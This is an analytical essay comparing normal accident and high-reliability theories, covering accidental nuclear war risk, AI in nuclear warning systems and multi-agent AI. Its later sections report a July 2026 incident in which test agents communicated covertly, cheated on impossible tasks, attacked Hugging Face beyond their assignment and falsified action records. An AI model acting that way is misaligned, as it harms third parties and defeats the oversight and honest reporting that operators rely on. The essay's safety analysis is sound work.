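With average inputs, the two countries spend about 14 hours a year in crisis, or 0.16 per cent of the time. Crises still account for about half of the model's risk. If leaders would never believe a false alarm in calm times, the average estimate of the risk falls to 1 per cent a year and the median to 0.3 per cent. The estimate then becomes roughly proportional to the chance of a crisis, which is a guess based on one to three events.

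In the model, crises are so dangerous partly because leaders need less evidence to believe a warning. Blair, whom the supplement quotes, wrote that NORAD in effect gave equal weight to satellites, radar and intelligence about the enemy's intentions, and that any two were enough for a high-confidence warning. In a crisis, the intelligence might already point to war, so one faulty satellite or radar sensor could produce a high-confidence warning without confirmation from the other system. NORAD was even prepared to treat a sensor that went dead as a sign of attack.

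The other reason is that leaders in the model have almost no time to decide about a missile from a nearby submarine, so officers often cannot explain an alarm soon enough. If both countries kept their submarines far from each other's coasts, and each believed the other was doing so, the median risk would fall from 0.9 to 0.3 per cent. Taking both forces off alert half the time would roughly halve the risk, but this follows directly from the assumption that forces off alert cannot launch by mistake. These comparisons are nevertheless more useful than the totals because they show which assumptions a policy would have to change.

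### Do other models improve on it?

Lundgren weighted mishaps by how easily somebody might mistake them for an attack, and the weights totalled 100 units of risk. He counted one actual mistake, the Soviet alarm of 1983, and estimated a 34.9 per cent chance that a mishap would have caused a nuclear war during the Cold War, or about 1 per cent a year. Without the 1983 incident, the estimate falls to 14.6 per cent, or about 0.4 per cent a year. Lundgren counted the incident as a failure because he thought Petrov had departed from procedure by reporting the alarm as false without hard evidence. A high-reliability theorist would count it as a success, so the model's most influential input depends on which theory the modeller accepts.

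Hellman estimated the risk of nuclear war from all causes at around 1 per cent a year by ruling out a higher and a lower figure. He thought 10 per cent was too high because the world had survived 66 years of mutual deterrence. He thought 0.1 per cent was too low because it would mean surviving about a thousand years, with perhaps fifteen crises like that of 1962. His case against the lower figure assumes that such crises are very dangerous. If each carried the risk Bundy estimated for 1962, the chance of getting through all fifteen would be 86 per cent, and 0.1 per cent a year would be quite plausible.

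Barrett and colleagues noted that their median was close to Hellman's figure. This is weak confirmation, because they took their estimate of how often crises occur from his earlier work and his figure also covers deliberate war. Rethink Priorities' *How likely is a nuclear exchange between the US and Russia* used history, expert opinion and forecasts to reach a figure of about 0.38 per cent a year for an exchange from any cause. That is less than half the fault-tree model's median for false alarms alone, although an exchange from any cause must be at least as likely as one from a false alarm.

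*A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War* (Baum, de Neufville and Barrett, 2018) is much broader, covering 14 scenarios and 60 historical incidents. It gives no probability because experts disagree about how close the incidents came to war, and any figure would have required "considerable guesswork". The model is better for identifying possible causes, but it does not supply the missing numbers.

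Brookings' *How not to estimate the likelihood of nuclear war* rejects such numbers, arguing that nobody can judge between one subjective estimate and another. It recommends identifying paths to war and making them less likely. Its warning against precise figures is fair, but a government that keeps missiles ready to launch on warning has already judged that the added deterrence outweighs the added risk of a mistake. The government cannot defend that choice without a rough idea of whether the annual risk is closer to one in 100 or one in a million.

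### Survivors and clusters

People can study the historical record only if someone has survived to do so. *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007) illustrates this with a catastrophe of probability *P* and a chance *Q* that observers exist afterwards. Among histories with observers, the share that include the catastrophe is *PQ*/(1 − *P* + *PQ*). If *P* is 50 per cent and *Q* is 10 per cent, that share is only 9 per cent, so observers who treated their own past as typical would badly underestimate the danger.

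The same reasoning weakens the evidence for a 5 per cent risk per incident over a 20 per cent risk. If there were only a one in ten chance that anybody would still be studying the question after a nuclear war, the absence of war so far would favour the lower figure by about 2.5 to 1 instead of 9 to 1. If nobody could survive a war, its absence would favour neither figure.

Pelopidas argues in *Power, luck, and scholarly responsibility at the end of the world(s)* (2020) that a "survivability bias" has shaped scholarship on nuclear weapons, and he thinks it matters a good deal. The bias is probably modest for most of the events at issue here, because many nuclear wars would leave historians alive and a single accidental detonation would leave nearly everyone alive. The absence of accidental detonations is therefore ordinary evidence.

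Clustering is a more serious problem. Multiplying the chances for 13 incidents assumes that their outcomes were independent. But three of the 13 date from October 1962 and another from the following month, and Kennedy's caution may have prevented war in several of them. In the extreme case, where one common factor decided all 13 outcomes, the chance of survival would be 95 per cent at the lower figure and 80 per cent at the higher one, so survival would favour the lower figure by only 1.2 to 1. The truth must lie between this extreme and full independence.

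Clustering also makes 75 years a misleading sample size. Hellman thinks the worst month of the 1962 crisis probably accounted for more than a tenth of the risk since 1955. If most of the danger comes in major crises, quiet years provide little evidence about it, and the sample is closer to three crises than to 75 years. At the usual 95 per cent confidence level, three crises without a war cannot rule out even a 63 per cent chance of war in each.

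### Telling luck from resilience

Armed Forces Journal's *Luck in war* separates luck in how an action turns out from luck in the circumstances a person happens to face. The nuclear record contains both. Maultsby's U-2 happened to glide far enough, and the false alarms of 1979 and 1980 happened to come when there was no military confrontation. To compare the two theories, it is useful to call an outcome lucky if it depended on something no safeguard controlled, which covers both kinds of luck. A safeguard here is anything, including trained people, that the organisation maintained to catch such errors and could expect to have on another day.

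By this definition, the officers who recognised the November 1979 alarm as false were a safeguard, while Arkhipov's presence on B-59 was luck, however good his judgement. Petrov is a mixed case because the Soviet Union had trained him and given him the job of assessing warnings, but nobody knows how many of his colleagues would have made the same decision.

Repeated trials of the same safeguard could answer that question, whereas more near-misses of the same kind would not. An organisation could show many officers the same realistic false warning, without telling them it was a test, and count how many believed it. The test would have to run well away from live systems, because test data have often caused false alarms. Something similar happened by accident in the Soviet missile forces in the 1970s, when about thirty command centres received a mistaken order to go on alert and one obeyed.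 That result is still compatible with a failure rate anywhere from about 0.1 to 17 per cent.

Records of where each false alarm stopped would also help distinguish resilient safeguards from luck. If safeguards are resilient, most alarms should end at an early check, with several independent checks remaining, even in crises. More alarms should reach the last check, or end only because the predicted explosion did not happen, if avoiding war has depended heavily on luck. The American counts for 1979 and early 1980 suggest fairly resilient safeguards on this measure, since only four warnings went past the first level of conference. But they come from a period without a major crisis, and Barrett and colleagues report that NORAD has chosen not to release its false-alarm rates since the mid-1980s.

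## What do the two theories imply for AI in nuclear warning and command?

Militaries automated parts of nuclear warning long before modern AI, and the false alarms of 1979 and 1980 came from that older equipment. In the older programs, people write the rules and the computer applies them. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green note in *A Stable Nuclear Future* (2019) that such programs often improve reliability in predictable settings but perform poorly in situations their rules don't cover. Machine learning, in which a program finds patterns in data, can handle messier information, but its errors are harder to anticipate because nobody wrote the rules it follows.

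Both theories predate this technology, so their implications for it have to be inferred. Those implications depend on whether a particular use of AI adds complexity, removes slack or gives people more time.

### Where AI could enter the system

| Use | Effect on complexity | Effect on time and slack |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting sensor data | Adds a step whose errors operators may not understand | Gives people time if it exposes false alarms early |
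| Advising leaders about an enemy's intentions | Merges many kinds of information into one judgement | Saves reading time but may hurry the decision |
| Planning strikes | Adds little if people can check the plans in peacetime | Removes a pause if planners rely on it during a crisis |
| Sending orders and protecting networks | Adds software to a critical path | Lets leaders wait longer if they trust the order to get through |
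| Launching | Connects sensors to weapons | Removes the last chance to stop |

AI is more promising for sorting sensor data than for judging intentions. Countries test missiles regularly, so a program can learn from many real launches. No country has launched a nuclear first strike against another nuclear power, so there is no record of what the preparations look like. The KGB still tried to predict one with a computer program called VRYAN, which was meant to compare Soviet and American strength so that Soviet leaders would know when they needed to strike first. Horowitz and colleagues report that intelligence officers tended to submit information that matched their leaders' fears, and that the program's assessments then reinforced those fears.

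The Soviet Perimeter system is the best-known case of automation near the point of launch. According to former Soviet officers, leaders would activate it in a crisis, and its sensors would then monitor Soviet territory for the light, radiation, tremors and pressure of nuclear explosions. If the system detected an explosion, it would check its link to the General Staff. If no order to halt came within a set time, between 15 minutes and an hour, it would pass launch authority to duty officers in a bunker. Some former officials say the Soviet Union never put such a system into service.

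The officers said Perimeter was meant to relieve pressure on Soviet leaders, who could wait out an ambiguous warning knowing that somebody would retaliate if they died. Automating steps close to the launch could therefore loosen the coupling earlier in the process. But an accidental nuclear explosion combined with a dead communication line could have met Perimeter's conditions, and the B-52 crash near Thule in 1968 showed how one accident might cause both.

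### What each theory advises

Normal accident theory supports giving leaders more time, removing unnecessary parts and keeping machines from linking warning to launch. It also gives a reason to be wary of "fusion", in which one program combines data from many sources. Under the NORAD rule that Blair described, any two of satellites, radar and intelligence were enough for a high-confidence warning. If each source wrongly indicated an attack 1 time in 100, independently, at least two would do so about 3 times in 10,000. If one program interpreted all three, and 1 time in 1,000 it wrongly made them all appear to show an attack, the total would rise to about 13 in 10,000. When the program made that error, officers would see three sources agreeing.

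High-reliability theory leaves more room for automation, but only in an organisation that can manage it. Operators would need to know how the program fails, practise with realistic false warnings and be free to contradict the program. Managers would have to reward people who reported its mistakes, as carrier crews rewarded the sailor who reported a lost tool. The organisation would also introduce the program slowly, because it can't learn by trial and error once the program's output can reach a president.

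Both theories advise against automatic launch, and both support showing operators what a sensor actually measured. Horowitz and colleagues give an example from 1983, when Petrov's screen displayed "launch" and "missile strike", although the satellite had detected only a flash. A display that showed "flash" would have left the interpretation to him. This takes an extra moment, but it also reminds the operator that the signal needs interpreting.

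The theories differ over whether excellent staff could make AI safe enough in a force that still plans to launch on warning. A supporter of Perrow's normal accident theory would change that plan first.

### Patriot and Aegis

Two American air defence systems show how much the organisation around a machine can matter. In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016), Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security treats the failures of the Army's Patriot system during the 2003 invasion of Iraq as normal accidents.

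On 24 March 2003 a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado, killing its crew. The computer had misclassified the aircraft as a missile that homes in on radars. A separate system for recognising friendly aircraft, which should have caught the error, also failed. The battery needed human approval to fire, and the operator gave it. An Army investigation later criticised a culture of "trusting the system without question".

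The Army then kept its Patriots on standby to prevent automatic firing, but this precaution created a new way to fire by mistake. On 2 April a battery falsely detected a ballistic missile, probably because of electromagnetic interference. The operator brought the system to "ready" to prepare for an engagement, but the battery was in automatic mode, so it fired at once. Its missile hit a US Navy F/A-18 and killed the pilot.

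These were two of only 11 Patriot engagements in the invasion, an error rate of 18 per cent. But the Army had deployed 60 batteries, and coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties, so the batteries had millions of chances to misidentify a friendly aircraft. Warning systems also run all the time, so even a very low error rate can produce regular false alarms.

The first accident also supports Sagan's view of learning. A Defense Science Board task force found that the system for recognising friendly aircraft had performed poorly in many training exercises, and was "puzzled" that nobody had properly fixed it. *Machine Failing* (Ding, 2024) argues that both theories are too narrow when applied to military software, and examines how militaries buy and develop it. The Patriot case supports this argument, because even an excellent crew could not have repaired that fault in the field.

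Scharre contrasts the Patriot with Aegis, the Navy's air defence system for ships. According to a reader's notes on his book *Army of none*, Aegis operators, rather like programmers, write and test the "doctrines" that set what the system will do automatically, so they understand them intimately. The notes also credit the influence of SUBSAFE, the Navy's submarine safety programme.

The contrast between Patriot and Aegis supports high-reliability theory, because both systems are highly automated but their operators related to them very differently. It is not a controlled comparison, however. Patriot crews in Iraq worked under an unusually crowded sky, and in July 1988 an Aegis cruiser, the USS *Vincennes*, shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's computer correctly showed the airliner climbing, but members of the crew misread the data under stress and believed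 it was diving towards them. The Patriot operators had made a different error by trusting their system too much.

### How readily do people follow a machine?

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence should cast doubt on it. Horowitz and Kahn tested for it in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), a survey experiment with about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China.

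Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or to an adversary's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they had seven or ten seconds in each of ten more rounds to identify an aircraft that was partly or entirely obscured. In most rounds they then received a recommendation from a human analyst or an AI algorithm and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the adviser was well tested or still in training, and whether the advice was right.

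People changed their answers 23 per cent of the time. After advice from the AI, the estimated chance of switching was 20 per cent for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, rose to a peak of 25 per cent for those with a moderate amount, and fell to 16 per cent for those with the most. People who got every practice round wrong switched more than 25 per cent of the time after AI advice, compared with 18 per cent for those with perfect practice scores.

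Switching is an imperfect measure of automation bias because it includes cases where people sensibly accepted good advice. Participants got an average of only 2.65 out of five practice rounds right, little better than guessing, so many had good reason to listen. A better measure is how often a switch corrected a mistake instead of creating one. Among people with low practice scores who switched after AI advice, those who knew least about AI corrected a mistake about half the time, and those who knew most did so nearly 70 per cent of the time. People who followed the advice blindly would also be right about half the time, since half the kinds of advice were wrong.

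A well-tested human analyst changed more minds than a well-tested algorithm did, although people preferred the algorithm when both were still in training.

The participants were members of the public with nothing at stake, not warning officers. Horowitz and Kahn reply that fairly junior personnel identify aircraft, and that they saw no reason to expect the public to do it differently. That reply is less convincing for missile warning, where officers train for years and handle many false alarms. The researchers also measured participants' experience of AI but did not assign it, so they cannot show that training would have the same effect. Still, the pattern is a reason to be cautious about relying on "trained operators", because a short course might lead officers to trust a program before they know enough to doubt it.

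Experience with a good machine can also make people less careful. Horowitz and colleagues describe flight simulator experiments in which people using very good but imperfect automated aids made more mistakes. They missed problems the aid did not flag, and they followed its advice even when their training suggested the aircraft might be in danger.

### The engineering case against AI

Nancy Leveson, the MIT engineer who criticised both theories in 2009, argued in a 2019 essay for the Nautilus Institute that AI does not belong in nuclear command at all. She calls it a technology "for which it is impossible to provide adequate trust". She attributes the safe record mostly to conservative engineering, such as the use of simple mechanical parts instead of software in warhead safety devices.

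She argues that nobody can test modern software exhaustively, and that parts can cause an accident while working as specified, as they did on the Mars Polar Lander. In another case, a Navy pilot on a planned test aimed a dummy missile at the aircraft in front and fired. An antenna was blocking the dummy, and the software, which could substitute another missile if the chosen one was badly placed, fired a live one instead.

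In 2005 analysts used one of Leveson's methods to look for ways the American missile defence system might launch an interceptor by accident. Leveson illustrates their findings with a fictional version of the system. In one scenario, a test command could reach a live launcher in the brief gap before the software detected that somebody had switched from simulators to real interceptors. In another, an order enabling the launcher to fire arrived after the order cancelling it, so the launcher acted on the wrong one. Analysts could find these faults because engineers had written down what each part was supposed to do, but a program that learns from examples has no such complete specification.

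Leveson's account of the past fits warheads better than warning systems. Ordinary software and electronics in warning systems produced several serious false alarms, which officers caught using independent data. Her objection to AI is strongest where an error could cause harm before anyone noticed, as in a launch system. AI has improved greatly since 2019, but high average performance does not provide assurance in situations nobody has tested. The case for a ban is weaker where AI only gives officers an additional reading and they keep all their existing sources.

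### Could AI reduce false alarms?

*Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes three ways AI could help. AI could use an object's speed, shape and altitude to tell whether it is a missile. Northrop Grumman was developing software to do this for the US Space Force in 2024. AI could also compare a suspected launch with the heat signatures of known missiles, and look for odd patterns in sensor readings that point to broken equipment.

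Past false alarms strengthen this case. A program that automatically checked each detection against launch notices, satellite orbits and test schedules might have explained both Moorestown alarms of 1962 and the Norwegian rocket of 1995 within seconds. A program could also easily have recognised the random numbers of June 1980 as impossible. In each case, officers would have gained time without giving up any authority.

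AI could reduce false alarms and still cause officers to be fooled more often, if it led them to trust the warnings more. Suppose officers see 100 false alarms a year and have a 1 in 1,000 chance of believing each one. They would be fooled about once in ten years. If AI removed 90 of the alarms and officers stayed equally sceptical, they would be fooled about once in a century. But if they came to trust the filtered warnings and believed 1 in 50, they would be fooled about once in five years. The remaining false alarms would also tend to be the most convincing. Podvig similarly thought the Soviet system's poor reliability had made it safer, because officers were less inclined to trust its warnings.

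A filter can also hide a real attack. Horowitz and colleagues cite research suggesting that Chinese officials worry more about missing an attack, while American officials worry more about a false alarm. A country that fears losing its weapons in a surprise attack may use the same technology to respond faster. The benefit therefore depends heavily on whether leaders use the time AI saves to check a warning or to act on it sooner.

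### What governments have promised

In November 2024 the United States and China agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, call this "a valuable first step" but say much more work is needed. Neither country can easily confirm what the other has automated, because software is hard to inspect from outside.

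The American defence act for 2025 contains a similar commitment. As quoted in Center for AI Policy's *FY 2025's NDAA Is a Valuable Yet Incomplete Accomplishment*, it states that AI should not compromise "the principle of requiring positive human actions" in carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. It adds that AI should not weaken nuclear safeguards through how weapons work or how crews validate orders. AGORA's *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, an entry in a database of AI laws, gives the section's title as a "sense of Congress", which usually expresses a view without imposing enforceable duties.

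Recent UN diplomacy has dealt mostly with autonomous weapons in general. Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* reports broad support for the resolution in the General Assembly. According to Arab News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), UN talks in November 2026 ended with a commitment to develop regulations by 2028, though Russian opposition weakened the agreement. Rules for weapons that choose their own targets would not necessarily cover a program that only advises a warning officer.

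Scharre and Depp wrote in June 2026 that nuclear AI was "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon, though work continued in areas such as the cybersecurity of command systems. Other projects may affect nuclear warning without being labelled nuclear AI. Agahi reports that the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit has announced plans for technology that would combine satellite, radar and intelligence data to identify threats. Combining data in this way could make separate sources share an error. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (2026) therefore calls for regular independent reviews of the whole nuclear enterprise, including the intelligence and cyber tools around it.

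### Is a human in the loop enough?

A "human in the loop" is a person who must approve an action before a machine carries it out. Keating (2026) observes in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* that people who rely on this safeguard presumably have someone like Petrov in mind. But the operator who approved the attack on the Tornado was also in the loop. Something more specific than a person's presence helped in past incidents.

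| Incident | What helped | What an AI system would have to preserve |
|---|---|---|
| Lost contact with Thule, 1961 | A radio link that did not share the fault | A source of information outside the AI |
| Simulated attack, November 1979 | Data direct from satellites and radars | Access to readings the AI has not interpreted |
| Faulty chip, June 1980 | Command posts saw different numbers | Displays that do not all depend on one program |
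| Soviet satellite alarm, 1983 | Petrov knew the equipment and could contradict it | Operators who know how the AI fails, with authority to reject its answer |

People also differ from one another. Only one of about thirty Soviet command centres obeyed the mistaken alert order of the 1970s. If the same program had decided for all of them, they would probably all have obeyed or all have refused. Writing about autonomous weapons, Scharre argues that thousands of people are very unlikely to make the same mistake in the same way, but thousands of copies of a program can. In *Single points of failure in military AI command*, Torges (2026) warns that replacing the people in a command network removes their independent judgement and could leave a single point of failure at the top.

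Officers could keep most of these protections while using AI if they had separate data, regular practice and enough time. They could also lose all of them without breaking the official commitments. For example, advisers might tell a president who has six minutes to respond that every source confirms an attack, when one program had interpreted every source. If the president then ordered a launch, the order would still comply with what the United States and China agreed, because a human would have made the decision.

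## What do the theories imply for other high-stakes AI systems?

Most organisations that use AI can stop it when something looks wrong. A company that switches off an AI program for an hour may lose money or annoy customers, but it does not risk the destruction a government might fear if it delayed a nuclear launch. It can therefore follow advice that nuclear forces find hard to take. Perrow would advise it to build in delays, and the Berkeley group would advise it to let even its most junior employee stop the program.

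Some uses of AI leave less slack than others. *Adaptive Accountability in Networked MAS* (2025) lists power grids, supply chains and financial trading among the places where groups of software agents already work. An AI agent is a program that carries out a task over many steps with little supervision, using tools such as a database or a payment system. An order for office furniture can wait a few days, but a trading agent can lose a large sum before anyone notices. It therefore makes more sense to apply the theories to particular uses of AI than to AI as a whole, just as Leveson and colleagues wanted Perrow to classify designs instead of industries.

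### Three early applications

In *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations* (2018), the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich argued that in high-risk uses, people and AI together must work as a high-reliability organisation. He turned the five hallmarks of such organisations into goals for designers. For example, an AI system should look for anomalies and near-misses in its own behaviour and combine several different models so that one model's errors matter less.

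Dietterich also advised against using AI where the people around it cannot achieve high reliability. Police in South Wales used face recognition at 15 public events, where it found 234 wanted people and raised 2,451 false alarms, making 91 per cent of its alerts wrong. He thought careful officers could still use it safely by checking every alert. But if American police put the same software in body cameras, an officer confronting someone who might be armed would have no time to check, even if the error rate were the same. Here high-reliability theory leads to much the same advice as Perrow's.

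Dietterich also proposes that AI monitor the staff for overconfidence and complacency, and halt operations when it finds either. This is less convincing, because the monitor would be one more part that could fail, and managers would have to accept its judgement of them.

Drawing on Perrow, the legal scholar Matthijs Maas suggested in *Regulating for ‘normal AI accidents’* (2018) that many AI systems might be even more prone to normal accidents than nuclear power, because operators cannot see how they reach their answers and errors can spread too fast for anyone to stop them. Automatic monitors and tripwires may add to the complexity. Maas also warned that operators may not know what a near-miss looks like in an AI system. This is a serious problem for high-reliability theory, which relies on people noticing small failures and learning from them.

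Maas allowed for exceptions to his claim that accidents are inevitable. A program that helps judges choose prison sentences may be biased, but courts act slowly enough for someone to check its output for errors. The claim is therefore most plausible for fast systems in competitive settings, such as trading and cyber warfare.

Williams and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures*, combined the theories in a checklist that a company can use before anything goes wrong. The company rates how complex and how tightly coupled the system around the AI is. It then asks four questions about whether people could step in:

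- How long does an output take to have an effect?
- Can people see what the system is doing?
- How often does anyone look?
- Can they correct a problem once they find it?

One rule in Williams and Yampolskiy's checklist calls for a backup that does not use AI if an AI system is hard to correct and the company cannot switch it off. Their rule to add central control around a risky AI component is harder to defend, because they also say that centralising a system tightens its coupling.

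The checklist depends on people's ability to imagine what could go wrong. Williams and Yampolskiy estimated that a robot vacuum cleaner could do at most a few hundred dollars' worth of damage. They later added a footnote about a similar robot that became tangled in the hair of someone sleeping on the floor, and paramedics had to free the person.

### Five agents and one wrong number

An invented case shows how the two properties apply to AI agents. A drinks wholesaler has five agents that share one database. After a software update, shops report their sales in bottles instead of boxes of twelve.

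Every agent does what its designers specified. The forecasting agent reports that demand has risen twelvefold. The purchasing agent orders twelve times the usual stock, and the pricing agent raises prices because demand appears to exceed supply. The payment agent checks the order against the forecast and pays the supplier because they match. The reporting agent then tells the manager that strong demand explains both the large order and the higher prices.

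This system is interactively complex because all five agents depend on one source of data, which the manager can see only indirectly. It is tightly coupled because the money leaves within seconds of the forecast. The payment agent's check is not an independent safeguard because it relies on the same wrong number as the order.

Testing each agent separately would not have revealed the problem. *The CASE Framework* (2026), a proposal for controlling AI agents in companies, expresses the total risk as a sum:

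total risk = Σ Rᵢ + Σ φ(i, j) + higher-order terms

Rᵢ is the risk from agent *i* on its own, φ(*i*, *j*) is the extra risk when agents *i* and *j* affect each other, and the higher-order terms cover larger groups. Five agents form 10 pairs and 10 groups of three, while fifty form 1,225 pairs and 19,600 groups of three. Tests of single agents measure only the first term, so a company would still have to find out how large the other terms are.

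The damage also depends on how far an error spreads. Suppose each affected agent passes an error on to an average of *k* others. If *k* is below 1, a single error affects 1/(1 − *k*) agents on average, which is two agents when *k* is 0.5 and ten when *k* is 0.9. If *k* is above 1, the error can keep spreading until there are no more agents to affect. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) warns that errors spread faster among agents that are closely connected and very similar. *A Criminology of Machines* (2025) compares this to the spread of disease in a crowded population.

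*The CASE Framework* recommends automatic cut-offs, separate groups of agents, different underlying models and a map of which agents depend on which. The table applies some of these measures to the wholesaler and adds a delay and an independent check.

| Change | Effect in this case | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Hold any order more than twice the usual size | The order waits for a person | Genuine surges wait too |
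| Let staff cancel orders for a day before payment | They have time to find the mistake | Restocking is slower |
| Check orders against the warehouse's own counts | The check no longer shares the error | Somebody must keep a second record |
| Separate the pricing agent from the forecast | The error reaches fewer agents | Prices respond less well to demand |
| Use a different AI model for payments | Little, because the data are wrong | Staff have another system to maintain |

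The limit on order size probably gives the most benefit for the effort. It takes a line or two of ordinary software, so it adds little of the complexity that Maas feared. Combined with the delay, it also improves the answers to Williams and Yampolskiy's four questions. With both changes, a manager who reads one report a day has a day to act and a specific reason to look at the order, instead of learning of it after the money has gone.

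Asking the manager to approve every step might work less well than setting a limit that rarely stops an order. *Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) warns that the burden of checking several agents encourages people to take mental shortcuts and trust the machine too much. The manager is more likely to pay full attention to a stopped order if stops are rare.

### The OpenAI incident of July 2026

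A real case with far more agents occurred in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit security flaws. It launched tens of thousands of agents and intended them to work in isolation from one another.

*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, an outside evaluator of AI systems, found that about 1,200 agents had communicated through a shared service. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Agents recognised that the attack was outside their assigned task but took part anyway.

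The trouble began mainly with impossible tasks. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed with one another. Agents rarely gave up and instead looked for ways to cheat. They attacked Hugging Face mostly to learn how the scoring worked, because they believed it included a check that would expose their cheating. OpenAI's version had no such check, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

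Much of this fits normal accident theory. The unsolvable tasks, the shared service and the agents' persistence were each manageable on their own. OpenAI had also trained some agents to work together, and believes this habit carried over to agents that were supposed to work alone.

But OpenAI also had warnings. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a team had seen an agent using a message board in May. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged similar activity, and on-call staff decided not to stop the test. In early July the agents' heavy use of the shared service caused an outage. OpenAI closed the security hole it knew about, rebuilt the service and restarted its tests on 7 July. The agents were exchanging messages again the next day.

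OpenAI says that the leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the message board or understand its significance. Dietterich says that high-reliability organisations circulate reports of anomalies widely, in the hope that somebody with the right expertise will see them. This might have helped OpenAI, because one team had information that the decision-makers lacked.

Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) argue in *Unsafe at any AUC* that disasters such as Three Mile Island and *Challenger* were foreseeable. They say people knew about the hazards, but organisational and economic pressures kept them from acting. The OpenAI case partly supports their argument. Perrow's reply about hindsight also has some force, since nobody had seen hundreds of agents organise an attack before. But stopping a test does far less harm than ignoring a real missile warning, so the staff did not need to be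 certain. A rule that anyone may stop a test, without blame for a false alarm, would suit this setting as well as it suits a flight deck.

Safeguards do not deserve all the credit for ending the attack, because many of the agents' runs stopped together early on 12 July and METR could not find out why. Hugging Face cut off the remaining access the next day. OpenAI did not connect the attack to its own agents until 20 July.

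OpenAI has since promised better isolation, tighter limits on internet access and more monitoring of its models. Isolation loosens the coupling, as Perrow advised. The company also delayed the release of a new model, which suggests it was willing to give up some speed for safety. Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their models had also hacked real systems during testing, according to Axios, so poor management at one company cannot be the whole explanation.

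### Reporting and outside scrutiny

High-reliability theory depends on people being able to report problems safely. OpenAI let METR's team work on its premises for six days and read more than a thousand transcripts, which is more than many organisations would have allowed. But OpenAI also set the dates the investigation covered and could remove non-public information from the report. METR and OpenAI agreed on seven questions, none of which covered the quality of OpenAI's safeguards or response.

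METR took no payment but used OpenAI's models for free in its analysis. It acknowledged that worry about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future had influenced some of its drafting decisions. Perrow raised a similar concern about the Berkeley group, which depended on the Navy to let it aboard. METR stands by its conclusions and has called for independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents. The Decoder reports that these investigations could take weeks or months.

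In October 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports both sides. OpenAI said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that an investigation had found the three broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. The researchers accused the company of putting its own interests ahead of safety. Korbak said he was told he had been fired for how he communicated with METR, and said talking to METR was his job. The three feared that the way OpenAI communicated about their dismissals had discouraged staff from disagreeing openly about safety.

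Outsiders cannot tell which account is right, because OpenAI has not explained exactly what the researchers did. If the researchers are right, the case resembles the punishment of inconvenient employees that Sagan described. OpenAI may instead have had a legitimate reason to act, since even a company that welcomes bad news has secrets to protect. Either way, employees who are unsure what they are allowed to share may tell outside investigators less, so a clear public rule would help.

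*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends that independent auditors examine whole AI companies, including how they make safety decisions and use models internally. The July incident supports this advice. The model mainly responsible was for internal research only, so an audit limited to OpenAI's public products would have missed it.

### Where the nuclear analogy breaks down

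AI changes much faster than the technologies in the Berkeley studies. Carrier crews had decades to learn from their mistakes, whereas Brundage and colleagues warn that an AI audit's findings may become misleading within days or weeks. In 2021, Williams and Yampolskiy wrote that AI systems either did not try to break out of their test environments or could not. Five years later, hundreds of agents had done so. This rapid change mostly supports normal accident theory, because staff cannot easily master a system that keeps changing. However, a company can repair software much faster than an air force can replace a warhead.

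Developers can also run thousands of copies of the same model, which makes common-mode failure more likely. Of the 533 agents METR looked at that had been using the message board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90 per cent quickly joined in. About 95 per cent of the agents in the attack were copies of one model. By contrast, only one of the Soviet command centres that received the mistaken alert order of the 1970s obeyed it. The comparison is rough, because the agents were already breaking the rules by using the board.

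The investigation had a similar weakness. METR could not read all the transcripts by hand, so it analysed them with a model that had taken part in the attack. METR found that this model often adopted the point of view of the agents it was meant to examine.

Copying AI models also supports the case for high-reliability theory, because it makes safeguards easier to test. A developer can give a model the same test a thousand times and count its mistakes, which would be impossible with a president responding to false warnings.

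Those tests are less reliable if the AI behaves differently during testing. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) describes this as a problem that high-reliability engineering largely does not face. An AI agent pursuing an aim that nobody gave it might look for a way around its operators, which a faulty valve does not do. In about 7 per cent of the transcripts that METR examined, agents had falsified parts of the record of their actions. All the cases it found were small, and the agents were trying to fool the automatic scoring system, not people.

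Both theories are weaker guides if an AI agent might deliberately work against its safeguards. High-reliability organisations learn from accurate records of their mistakes, which such an agent might corrupt. In normal accident theory, failures coincide by chance, but an agent could search for the combination that defeats every safeguard. Perrow's pessimism about adding safeguards may still be right, though for a reason closer to computer security than to his own theory. Sagan's warning that adding guards increases the risk of a traitor among them is more relevant here than the valve problems at Three Mile Island.

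Independent checks matter more if a model's own test results may mislead. In a pilot study of ten papers on AI safety, Navaie found none that reported an independent check of its main claim. The sample is tiny and only one person coded it, but the result suggests that such checks are uncommon.

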